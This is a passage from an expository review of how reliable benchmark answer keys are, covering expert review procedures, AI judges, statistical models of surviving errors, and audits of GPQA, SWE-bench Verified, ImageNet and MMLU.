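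The maintainers accepted about 68% of the 47 human fixes, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way because the sample is so small. They rated about 85% of the fixes as at least 80% of the way to an acceptable one, so the rejections do not mean that a third of the references are wrong. They also worked without the automated checks they would normally use. METR allows for this variation by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a score of 50%.

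In medicine, OpenAI has tested whether doctors can improve on what models write. Its benchmark HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations, and a model grades each response against criteria that doctors helped create. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the responses of models from September 2024 by editing them, while doctors who wrote their own responses scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited responses from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' responses.

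Doctors still scored lower than the model when they had unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that their responses scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, and 48.1 without it.

These scores are poor evidence that the models would give better care. OpenAI notes that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers. The criteria may also favour long responses. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI search summaries, and 70% of the criteria it used describe content to include and the rest describe content to avoid. A typical doctor's answer is also not the best that doctors can give. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*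 (2023), an earlier comparison, acknowledges that collecting one answer per question from physicians reveals little about the range of answers they might give.

### Can a reference grade a model that is better than it?

If models write better answers than experts, the experts' answers may seem no longer usable for grading them. This argument has three premises: the score rewards agreement with the reference, the model's answer is sometimes better than the reference, and the grader cannot distinguish a better answer from a wrong one. If all three are true, a model loses points for its best answers, and its score doesn't show how good it is.

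This conclusion is too strong for short factual answers. Suppose the keys are right for 90% of the items, and the models' mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the keys. If a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong key, a model that is right 95% of the time matches about 85.5% of the keys, and a model that is right 99% of the time matches about 89.1%. Both models are more accurate than the keys, but the better one still scores higher. The argument is much stronger when models and keys share mistakes, as with the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, where a model could gain points by remembering old guidelines.

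For open tasks, similarity to one reference text is a poor measure of quality. A common alternative is a rubric. An expert can often list what a good answer should contain without being able to write one that contains it all, so a model can score higher on a rubric than the expert who wrote it would, as in the HealthBench results.

But a rubric can be wrong too. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for criteria that people chose and weighted without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. A rubric also gives no credit for a good point its author did not think of.

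Applying a rubric also takes judgment, and AI judges are only moderately reliable at it. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that three leading models disagreed with physicians and with one another when they scored the same responses against the same rubric. Some matched the agreement between physicians on particular tasks, but none did on all five. More detailed rubrics may not help. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), such rubrics led AI judges to mark more medical responses as incomplete, but the judges remained close to chance at ranking complete responses above incomplete ones.

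Pairwise comparison needs no rubric. The judge only decides which of two responses is better, so the reference can be imperfect and a model can beat it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they could replace the human reference with the work of stronger models over time. This would keep the benchmark useful for comparing models, but the scores would no longer show how the models compare with human experts.

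The method still depends on judges who can recognise the better response, and the evidence that they can is mixed. When further experts reviewed work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to the human expert's, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. An automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another (71%). In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval tasks to compare the economic value of AI work with the energy it uses, an AI judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (about 72%), but the sample is too small to show whether the judge is as reliable as a second expert.

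## Independent checking by experts before release

Before publishing a benchmark, its builders usually ask other experts to check the items. How many wrong reference answers this removes depends on what the reviewers see, how many of them check each item, how much time and pay they get, and what happens when one of them objects.

### Solving the question or reviewing the key

In blind solving, a match with the key means two people reached the same answer separately. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a private set of very hard mathematics problems, uses two blind solvers for each problem. Both must work out the correct answer from scratch before they can approve the problem, and they check for ambiguous wording. The builders revised or dropped problems that failed this check.

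A quicker approach is to have the reviewer outline a method before reading the reference solution. In the audit for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, one physicist did this for each problem in two of the benchmarks. The outline makes it easier to notice unstated assumptions in the reference solution. It is weaker evidence than a full solution, though, because the reviewer then checks the details by following the reference solution's steps.

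Experts review much faster when they can see the answer. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that detect anomalies, used this method to test an AI grader. Blind scoring would have required experts to give every response five interrelated marks, and the team thought they would either tire or get through too few responses. Instead, five experts saw the reference answer, the response, and the AI's mark and explanation, then said whether they agreed. They agreed with the AI on 93.8% of a sample of 370 questions. None of the five had worked on the questions, so they had no work of their own to defend, but they may still have agreed in some cases by simply accepting the mark they were shown.

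Builders can also withhold some information from reviewers. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), reviewers see a model's answer only after writing their own rubric, and the automated scores only after grading the answer. This order keeps the automated scores from influencing the human grade, but the check of the reference solution is not blind because reviewers can read that solution from the start.

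### Anchoring on a visible answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who can see the reference answer is likely to ask whether it is defensible, and a wrong answer can often be defended if it is plausible.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked suggested figures for companies' carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Workers who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than workers without this extra task. Workers sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how much better they would have done without one. The workers were also not experts,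 who may be more confident in their own answers.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether experts rely on a model's answer when they can see it. One clinician answered 319 medical exam questions, and nine others divided the same questions among themselves. None of them saw the answer key, but they could all see a long answer by an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers had chosen the questions so that, according to the key, this answer was wrong 80% of the time. After the first 149 questions, they warned the clinicians that the model did badly on the set. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model less often (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other nine showed no significant change. It seems that at least one reviewer had been relying on the model's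 answer, so hiding the key is not enough if reviewers can see another answer.

AI reviewers also correct fewer errors when they see an earlier label. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), AI judges corrected 21.6% of errors without one and 11.3% when the prompt included one. On a separate set of 219 cases, a wrong label reduced their accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The prompts with labels also contained other information about the cases, so the label may not explain the whole effect.

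A visible answer can also make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI judges decide whether the tests in coding benchmarks reject valid solutions. When the judges could see the original developers' fix, their agreement rose from κ = 0.78 to 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). But on 138 tasks whose status was already known, their accuracy did not measurably change.

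Agreement between reviewers is stronger evidence when they have not seen the reference answers. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark on insurance claims, two pairs of claims experts judged a sample of cases with the reference labels, rationales and payouts hidden. The experts in each pair agreed on about 91% of their judgments. This suggests that the claim files and rules usually determine an answer, although two experts can agree with each other and still disagree with the reference answer.

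### Why rerunning the author's derivation repeats its errors

A reviewer who follows the author's solution line by line can catch a slip in the algebra, but an omission is harder to catch because every line may be correct. Omissions are also harder to catch when a program produces the answer keys and the reviewer runs it again.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found several errors of this kind in an audit of nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, models calculate how much tax a person owes. The tax form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. In one case the result was 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, and the program that computed the reference answers kept the negative number. It then added the remaining amounts, which total $703, and produced a refund of $387.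 With the zero, the person owes $703. Restoring this rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

Rerunning the program would give a refund of $387 every time. Xiao and Cai found the error by comparing the program with the form. They also checked OpenExempt, a benchmark about property that debtors can protect from their creditors. They reran its code on 300 test questions and reproduced every published answer, but some answers conflicted with other parts of the benchmark. For one married couple's $8,200 car, the code gave a maximum protected value of $4,450 because it applied an exemption once where the benchmark's own annotations allow it twice. Another part of the benchmark protected the full $8,200. Xiao and Cai do not say which figure is legally right, only that $4,450 cannot be the maximum if the $8,200 figure is correct.

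Two errors can also cancel out. In DeonticBench, another of the nine, a taxpayer called Alice can claim $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her father Bob. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, which still gives $4,000. A reviewer who fixed only the double counting would make the total wrong.

The audit has weaknesses. AI models did much of the reading, no domain experts took part, and the models that reviewed a suspected error usually saw the suspicion first, which can bias them toward finding a fault. For 24 cases from one benchmark, however, three models answered from the policy and question alone. Anyone with the form can confirm the tax error without relying on the audit.

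### Expertise, time and pay

Reviewers need to know the author's field, and often the author's specialty within it. In the physics audit, reviewers could choose problems that matched their expertise. Recchia and colleagues reassigned a question if the reviewer reported not knowing enough about it. This rule is useful because a reviewer who doesn't know the subject well enough can do little except trust the author.

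Time limits have a similar effect. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had only a few minutes, so they could hardly have solved most questions and had to rely on the rationale.

Blind checking by experts is expensive. The InsClaimBench team paid its four experts the equivalent of 35 days of their regular pay, and together they checked about 10% of the benchmark.

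What the organisers pay for also matters. A flat fee per item rewards speed, and approving an item is usually the fastest option. A bonus for each confirmed error encourages reviewers to search for errors, but also to raise doubtful objections that someone else has to assess. Paying blind solvers for matching the key makes them work harder, but it may tempt them to guess what the author intended when the question is flawed. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that the amount of work attached to each choice may matter more than a bonus. If a reviewer can approve an item with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form encourages approval. The business benchmark's form favours rejection, because a reviewer who rejects the question or its solution can stop there.

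### Adjudication and repeat checks

For a set of 650 short programs in *FindTheFlaws*, two programmers judged whether each program was correct. In 32 cases, they disagreed with each other or both disagreed with the original label, and a university lecturer with a doctorate in computer science made the final decision. It is important to include cases where both reviewers reject the label, because if only disputes between reviewers are adjudicated, a wrong label can survive when the reviewers agree that it is wrong.

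An adjudicator can also be anchored by knowing which answer is the benchmark's. The experts in *DeepFact* avoided this by comparing two verdicts without knowing which came from the benchmark. A benchmark builder could present a disputed key and the reviewer's answer the same way.

A repair can introduce a new error, so an edited item needs another check. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark of 731 coding tasks, accepts an engineer's repair only if a human or automated solver that has not seen the solution can implement the edited instructions and pass the hidden tests. This shows that the instructions contain enough information for at least one solver to pass, but examining whether the tests accept every valid solution would take several different implementations.

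### How many wrong keys survive

Suppose that each reviewer catches a wrong key with probability q, and that the builders remove or correctly repair every item in which any reviewer catches a wrong key. One reviewer misses a wrong key with probability 1 − q. If k reviewers work independently, they all miss it, and it stays in the benchmark, with probability (1 − q)ᵏ.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and two reviewers with q = 0.6 check each item. Each reviewer misses 40% of the wrong keys, so both miss 0.4² = 16% of them, or 16 items. If the builders remove the other 84 and keep all 900 correct items, 16 of the 916 accepted items are wrong, or about 1.7%. The table gives this share for other values, again starting with 10% wrong keys.

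| Chance that one reviewer catches a wrong key | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Wrong objections make these figures worse. If each reviewer in the example also objects to 20% of the correct keys, and the builders drop every disputed item, only 576 of the 900 correct items remain (900 × 0.8²). The 16 wrong items also remain, so the error rate rises to 2.7%.

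The value of q is usually unknown, but builders can measure it by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, more than 400 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* examined each of three papers that contained nine deliberately inserted major errors. They found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine, or roughly 30%. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the same study as evidence that reviewers are usually poor at spotting such flaws. Reviewing a paper differs from checking one short answer, and blind solvers may do much better, but the result is a good reason not to assume that q is high.

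The formula also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. They often aren't, because people in one field learn from the same textbooks and may share a misconception with the author. Suppose that 30 of the 100 wrong keys come from a mistake that every reviewer would make, and that each reviewer has an 86% chance of catching any of the other 70. The average reviewer still catches 60% of the wrong keys, but two reviewers together miss about 31 instead of 16, and the error rate among accepted items is 3.4% instead of 1.7%. Adding more reviewers would not remove the 30 shared errors.

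If the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong key varies from key to key, with average q, the share of wrong keys that survives two reviewers is (1 − q)² plus the variance of that chance. The more the errors differ in how easy they are to catch, the more (1 − q)² alone understates how many survive. Choosing a reviewer with different training may therefore help more than adding a third reviewer from the same department.

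### GPQA

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from 2023, is an early example of a benchmark with several rounds of blind solving. Each question went through these steps:

1. An expert wrote the question, four options and an explanation of the answer.
2. Another expert in the field answered the question and then commented on it.
3. The writer revised the question in response.
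4. A further expert answered the revised version and commented on it.
5. Three skilled people from outside the field tried to answer it, with free use of the web.

Writing and checking each question took roughly two hours of paid time, with about 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each expert check and 20 for each non-expert. The organisers paid almost $100 an hour on average, with large bonuses for non-experts who answered correctly, and the whole project cost about $120,000.

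The non-experts tested whether the answers were hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they got only 34% right despite spending more than 30 minutes on each question, while guessing would have given 25%. Their low score is weak evidence that the reference answers are correct, because non-experts would also fail to match a wrong answer.

Before any filtering, the experts who checked the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The organisers then read the experts' comments on the other 35% and found that in a quarter of these cases the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74%.

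The true share of wrong keys could be lower or higher than 26%. Some experts must have failed on sound questions without realising it, since even specialists in the same subfield know different things. But the experts admitted their mistakes after seeing the key, so a few may have accepted a plausible wrong answer.

The main version of GPQA has 448 questions, and its most widely used subset, Diamond, has 198. A question qualified for Diamond if both checking experts chose the key, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. If a key is wrong and both experts guess at random among four options, they will both pick it only one time in 16. A misconception they share with the question's writer is a more serious risk, and excusing one expert's mistake weakens the filter a little. When Recchia and colleagues had other experts review Diamond,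 they marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable.

One obvious gap in the procedure was that writers revised their questions after the first expert's comments but not after the second's. The second expert on one quantum physics question pointed out that it treated a property of a process as a property of a state, but the wording stayed the same.

### HEART-Bench

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example with a very different result. It has 673 questions about which of four responses a fictional character would choose in a given situation. AI models drafted the responses, and a team of experts selected and edited them to fit each character's personality and past. The wrong options are other characters' responses to the same situation.

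Four experts who had not helped build the benchmark then audited 176 of the items. Three of them answered each item with the key hidden. All three chose the key on 157 items (89.2%), and two of the three did so on the other 19. The fourth expert examined those 19 and upheld every key, so the audit led to no changes.

The three HEART-Bench experts individually matched the key about 96% of the time, compared with 65% for experts in GPQA. The higher figure doesn't mean that HEART-Bench has better keys, because the tasks were different. GPQA experts had to solve graduate-level problems and could fail even if the key was right, whereas HEART-Bench experts had to judge which response suited a character, and the wrong options had been written for other characters. The result does show that the keys reflect more than the taste of the team that wrote them. For a fictional character, there may be no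 better standard of correctness than such agreement.

The audit found no wrong keys in a sample of 176 items, but the other 497 could still contain some. By the statistical rule of three, if auditing every item would have changed more than about 1.7% of the keys, a sample of this size would have included at least one of those keys at least 95% of the time. This limit applies only to errors that these experts could detect.

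Peng and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen all 673 items, and it found no problems. This is much weaker evidence than the blind audit because the model could see the answer key and had selected the wrong options in the first place.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how many defects can get past three reviewers. In the original SWE-bench, the tests come from the change that fixed each bug, and they sometimes check for details missing from the bug report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report describes the library ignoring a certain setting, but a solution passes only if it displays a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a later discussion, which the model cannot see.

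OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python to remove such tasks. They had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully, but they did not need to know the software projects in advance. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the description was too vague and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either rating, or if it had any other major problem.

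This rule is deliberately strict, since a defective task stays in only if all three reviewers miss the defect or think it minor. It removed 68.3% of the tasks. At least one reviewer objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the description in 38.3%. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter probably removed some good tasks. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many of the longest tasks as possible and picking the rest at random.

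By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the slowdown came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI rechecked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified every problem they flagged. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

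In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests accepted only solutions written in one particular way. For example, one task asks for diagrams that show Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One description reports a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two other bugs. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

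If these verdicts are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. The audit does not establish a rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, not a random sample. A test that rejects valid solutions makes a model fail, so flawed tasks are likely to be much more common among these 138 than among the other 362. Applying the audit's 59.4% rate to all 500 tasks would therefore seriously overestimate the number of flawed tasks.

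But the true rate is probably above 16%, since some of the other 362 tasks may also be flawed. A model can pass an unfair test if it guesses the expected detail or has memorized the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to release notes that describe the parameter the tests require.

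Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges read the description and tests of all 500 tasks in the set, and both judged the tests too strict in 117 of them (23%). On tasks whose status was already known, the judges had caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for both error rates gives (0.234 − 0.04)/(0.89 − 0.04), which is still about 23%. This correction is rough because the known cases were probably clearer than average.

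Some direct evidence also suggests that the flags are right. Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests in the flagged tasks, and 61% of the solutions that had failed only those tests then passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed. Some of the newly accepted solutions may be wrong, since looser tests catch fewer errors.

The survival formula can be used to estimate what share of flaws each original reviewer caught. The reviewers removed about 1,160 tasks and let through at least 82 flawed ones. If every removal was justified, 82 of 1,242 flawed tasks survived, or 6.6%. If the three reviewers were also independent and equally likely to catch any flaw, then (1 − q)³ = 0.066, so each caught about 60%. Under the same assumptions of independence and equal skill, this is an upper limit, because some removals were probably unnecessary and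 some flawed tasks are probably still undetected. If the reviewers shared blind spots, each may have caught more than this, with the second and third adding less than the formula predicts.

More engineers reviewed each task in the recheck than in the earlier check, and they also had a better idea of where to look. A strong model had already tried each of the 500 tasks 64 times, and its failures had narrowed the search to 138.

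## What it shows when AI models reject the reference answer

OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified by rechecking the ones that a strong model kept failing, on the suspicion that their keys were wrong. The builders of many hard benchmarks keep questions that models fail, because they take the failures as a sign of difficulty. A *rejection*, in which a model's answer does not match the key, can have either cause. Which is more likely depends on how common wrong keys are and how good the models are.

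### How likely the key is to be wrong

Let e be the share of items with wrong reference answers, d the chance that a model rejects a wrong reference answer, and a the chance that it rejects a correct one. If a benchmark has 1,000 items and e = 0.05, then 50 reference answers are wrong and 950 are correct. If d = 0.9, the model rejects about 45 of the 50 wrong answers.

A weak model with a = 0.8 also rejects 760 of the right keys. That makes 805 rejections, and the key is wrong in 45 of them, or about 6%. A strong model with a = 0.1 rejects only 95 right keys, so 45 of its 140 rejections, or about 32%, point to a wrong key. In general,

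P(wrong key | rejection) = ed / (ed + (1 − e)a).

The numerator is the share of all items where the model rejects a wrong key, and the denominator is the share where it rejects the key, right or wrong. The table gives the result for other values, with d = 0.9 throughout.

| Chance that the model rejects a right key (a) | 2% of keys wrong | 5% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
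| 30% | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| 10% | 16% | 32% | 50% |
| 1% | 65% | 83% | 91% |

A rejection multiplies the odds that the key is wrong by d/a, which is 1.1 for the weak model and 9 for the strong one. A rejection by the weak model is almost no evidence that the key is wrong, because that model rejects nearly everything.

The value of a reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the model's, since a correct answer that the grader fails to recognise also counts as a rejection. The value of d is below 1 because a model can match a wrong key by guessing, making the same mistake as the question's author, or having memorised the key.

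An auditor can also wait until several models reject the same key. If three strong models made mistakes independently, they would all reject a correct key 0.1% of the time (0.1³) and a wrong key 73% of the time (0.9³). When all three rejected a key, it would be wrong about 97% of the time. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the true figure is lower.

### Adversarial filtering

An adversarial filter keeps the items whose keys the chosen models reject, so the same formula gives the share of those items with wrong keys. In the example, filtering with the weak model keeps 805 items and barely changes the error rate. Filtering with the strong model keeps 140 items, and nearly a third of them have wrong keys. As models improve, the filter removes more sound items but still keeps most of those with wrong keys.

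Builders such as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam filter anyway to keep a benchmark difficult, but someone then has to check the questions that remain. In the strong model's case, reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 45 wrong reference answers (89%) to bring the error rate back to 5%, though they would have only 140 items to read instead of 1,000.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested this argument on image benchmarks. No experiment could refute the formula, which follows from the definitions, but one can test whether models reject wrong labels much more often than right ones. Guo used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which other researchers had relabelled from scratch. By their labels, 11.1% of the originals are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found a lower rate, partly because they had people check only the images that a model had flagged.

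Guo then applied filters of different strictness, using up to 66 image classifiers. The first two columns of figures below are Guo's, and the last two are calculated from them using the formula.

| Filter | Images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Share of all wrong labels kept (d) | Share of all right labels kept (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier must fail | about 25% | 28% | about 63% | about 20% |
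| All 66 must fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% | about 1.7% |

The stricter filter raised d/a from about 3 to about 12, and 61% of the images it kept had wrong labels. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier identified correctly, which is what a builder would hope to find. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' confidence in the label, lowest first, which is a common way to look for errors. Among the same number of images from the top of this list, 58% had wrong labels.

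The effect can be even larger when the classifiers are very accurate. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only 0.8% of the labels disagree with the most common human judgment. The best classifiers almost never misclassify a correctly labelled image, so the strictest filters kept only 13 to 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels.

Two results go the other way, the first of them on questions about pictures. In the benchmark VQA v2, ten people answered each question and the most common answer became the key. Guo calls a key *disputed* if fewer than half of the ten gave it. About 19% of the keys in VQA v2 are disputed, and the share rises to 66% among the questions that six models all fail. Guo therefore expected a high share in AdVQA, a benchmark whose builders kept questions that a model had answered incorrectly, but the share was only 10.5%.

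AdVQA also excludes questions that annotators judged invalid, which would explain the low figure. However, Guo offers this explanation only after seeing the result, and AdVQA's questions differ from those in VQA v2, so they may have had fewer disputed keys to begin with. Also, a disputed key isn't necessarily wrong.

The second exception is ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that a classifier got wrong. One person labelled a sample without seeing the original labels, and 10% of the original labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. After the filtering, people picked out clear pictures of single objects. The classifier could also choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet, 24% of the labels it kept were wrong, far below the 60% expected for a filter that keeps so few images.

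The formula describes the items as they leave the filter, so these exceptions don't contradict it. A good check afterwards can remove wrong keys, so filtering alone doesn't show that a published benchmark is full of them. Without such a check, the errors can remain. In ImageNet-Hard, another filtered benchmark, 32% of the images that come from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

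Guo's data consist of pictures and everyday questions, so the percentages may not carry over to expert-written benchmarks. The mechanism should still apply, because it requires only that models match correct reference answers more often than incorrect ones.

### Unanimous rejection as an audit method

The high share of wrong keys among rejected items is useful to an auditor because it is the audit's precision. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used a strict version of this method on MMLU, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions and looked for those where all 12 models agreed on an answer other than the key.

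There were 69 such questions. The key was wrong in all 63 that Yue and Vance could resolve, and six remain unresolved. Even if all six unresolved keys are right, the precision is 91%. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

One of the questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because if someone buys an imported system for $1,000, consumption rises by $1,000 and net exports fall by $1,000, so GDP does not change.

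The method's recall was much worse. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions. The 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of those 85 original keys, or 40%. These 85 are a fairer basis for measuring recall than all the known errors, because the other 29 were found only through the models' rejections.

Together, the two methods found 114 wrong reference answers, or 2.1% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, because the expert review had found only 34 (54%) of the 63 errors that the models exposed. If the review covered all 5,406 questions and found errors independently of the models, its 85 corrections would be about 54% of all the errors, for a total of about 157. Even this may be too low, since some errors are probably easier for both experts and models to notice.

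Recall is low because all the models must reject a key for it to be flagged, so a single model that matches a wrong key is enough to hide it. If each of 12 models independently rejected a wrong key 93% of the time, all 12 would reject it only 42% of the time. Strong models also differ more than their scores suggest. Yang and Wang (2026) report in *Benchmark Illusion* that models with similar accuracy on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, can still give very different answers to individual questions.

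Memorisation may also hide some errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which presents the original expert review, points out that knowing the subject should not lead a model to a wrong key, so a model that matches one may have seen the question and key in training. An audit based on model disagreement could therefore miss a larger share of the errors in an old public benchmark than in a new one.

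#### Looser rules

An auditor can find more errors by also checking questions where a few models agree with the reference answer, but this produces more false alarms. Before comparing 15 models on statistics exams in *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the key. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one high school exam and none in two other exams. One of the wrong keys listed three sampling methods as simple random, stratified and convenience, when the correct order was stratified, simple random and convenience.

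The other questions they rechecked were hard, depended on a picture, or needed a result from an earlier question that the model had not seen. A rejection therefore shows only that a question needs attention, and a reviewer still has to find out why. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, sent questions with extreme patterns of answers from 21 models to a panel of reviewers. If the panel was split on whether to keep a question, it was returned for revision.

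#### When the model is better than the question's author

If a model is strong enough, a single rejection of a reference answer can be worth investigating. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, without discarding those that AI could solve. Each would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and software tools, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50.

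Several answers that the researchers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the errors were in the experts' solutions. Under the formula, even if only 5% of keys are wrong, a model that rejects 90% of the wrong keys (d = 0.9) and 2% of the right ones will be correct in about 70% of its rejections.

The answer format also helped, because the researchers turned most of the answers into numbers that are very hard to guess, so a model is unlikely to match a key by luck. However, an automated analysis later found two problems whose wording allowed either of two conventions, and the researchers had to accept the answers from both. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a contributor's tool and the tested model make the same mistake, the model's answer matches the key and nobody investigates.

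Checking only the rejected keys also biases the results, because it can only raise the model's score. If the model matches a wrong key, it gets credit for a wrong answer, and the auditor never checks that item. An auditor who wants a fair score also has to check some items where the model and the key agree.

### Failing together and agreeing on an answer

Models that all reject the reference answer may still disagree about the correct one. If ten models give ten different answers, the question is probably just hard. If they all give the same answer, either they are right or they share a mistake.

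*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) illustrates the difference between models all missing a question and models agreeing on the same wrong answer, using 37 older models and more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. All 37 models missed 160 of the questions, but the key was correct for most of them. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option instead of the key's answer. Six of those seven were defective, because the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. If the models had picked wrong options at random, only about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one.

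Newer models agree with one another more often when they reject a reference answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on several medical benchmarks, and all 12 missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of these (88%), at least eight models gave the same answer. One question from PubMedQA, a set of questions based on medical research papers, asks whether the Barthel index is enough on its own to judge how stroke patients have fared. The index measures how well people manage everyday activities. The reference answer is "yes", but all 12 models answered "no".

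A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then reviewed the keys. It judged 65 of the 107 (61%) to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, compared with 60 of the 445 (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. The difference fits the formula, but the 61% includes outdated and ambiguous items as well as wrong ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 may share mistakes with the other 12 models.

Agreement among models that reject the key is also more informative when a question has many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, they must all give the same answer, so their agreement adds no information beyond the rejection itself. On a question that asks for an exact number, identical answers from separate models are very unlikely to be a coincidence, although they may still come from a shared mistake.

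A reference answer may be right even when every model rejects it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* collects answers by 71 models to 13,868 MMLU questions. On one question about American constitutional law, none of the models gave the reference answer, D, and five of the six models whose answers are displayed chose B. An auditor should certainly ask a lawyer about this question, but models could easily have picked up the same misconception about legal reasoning.

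### Mistakes that models share

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three small models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two models were both wrong according to the answer key, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the rate fell to 26–27%.

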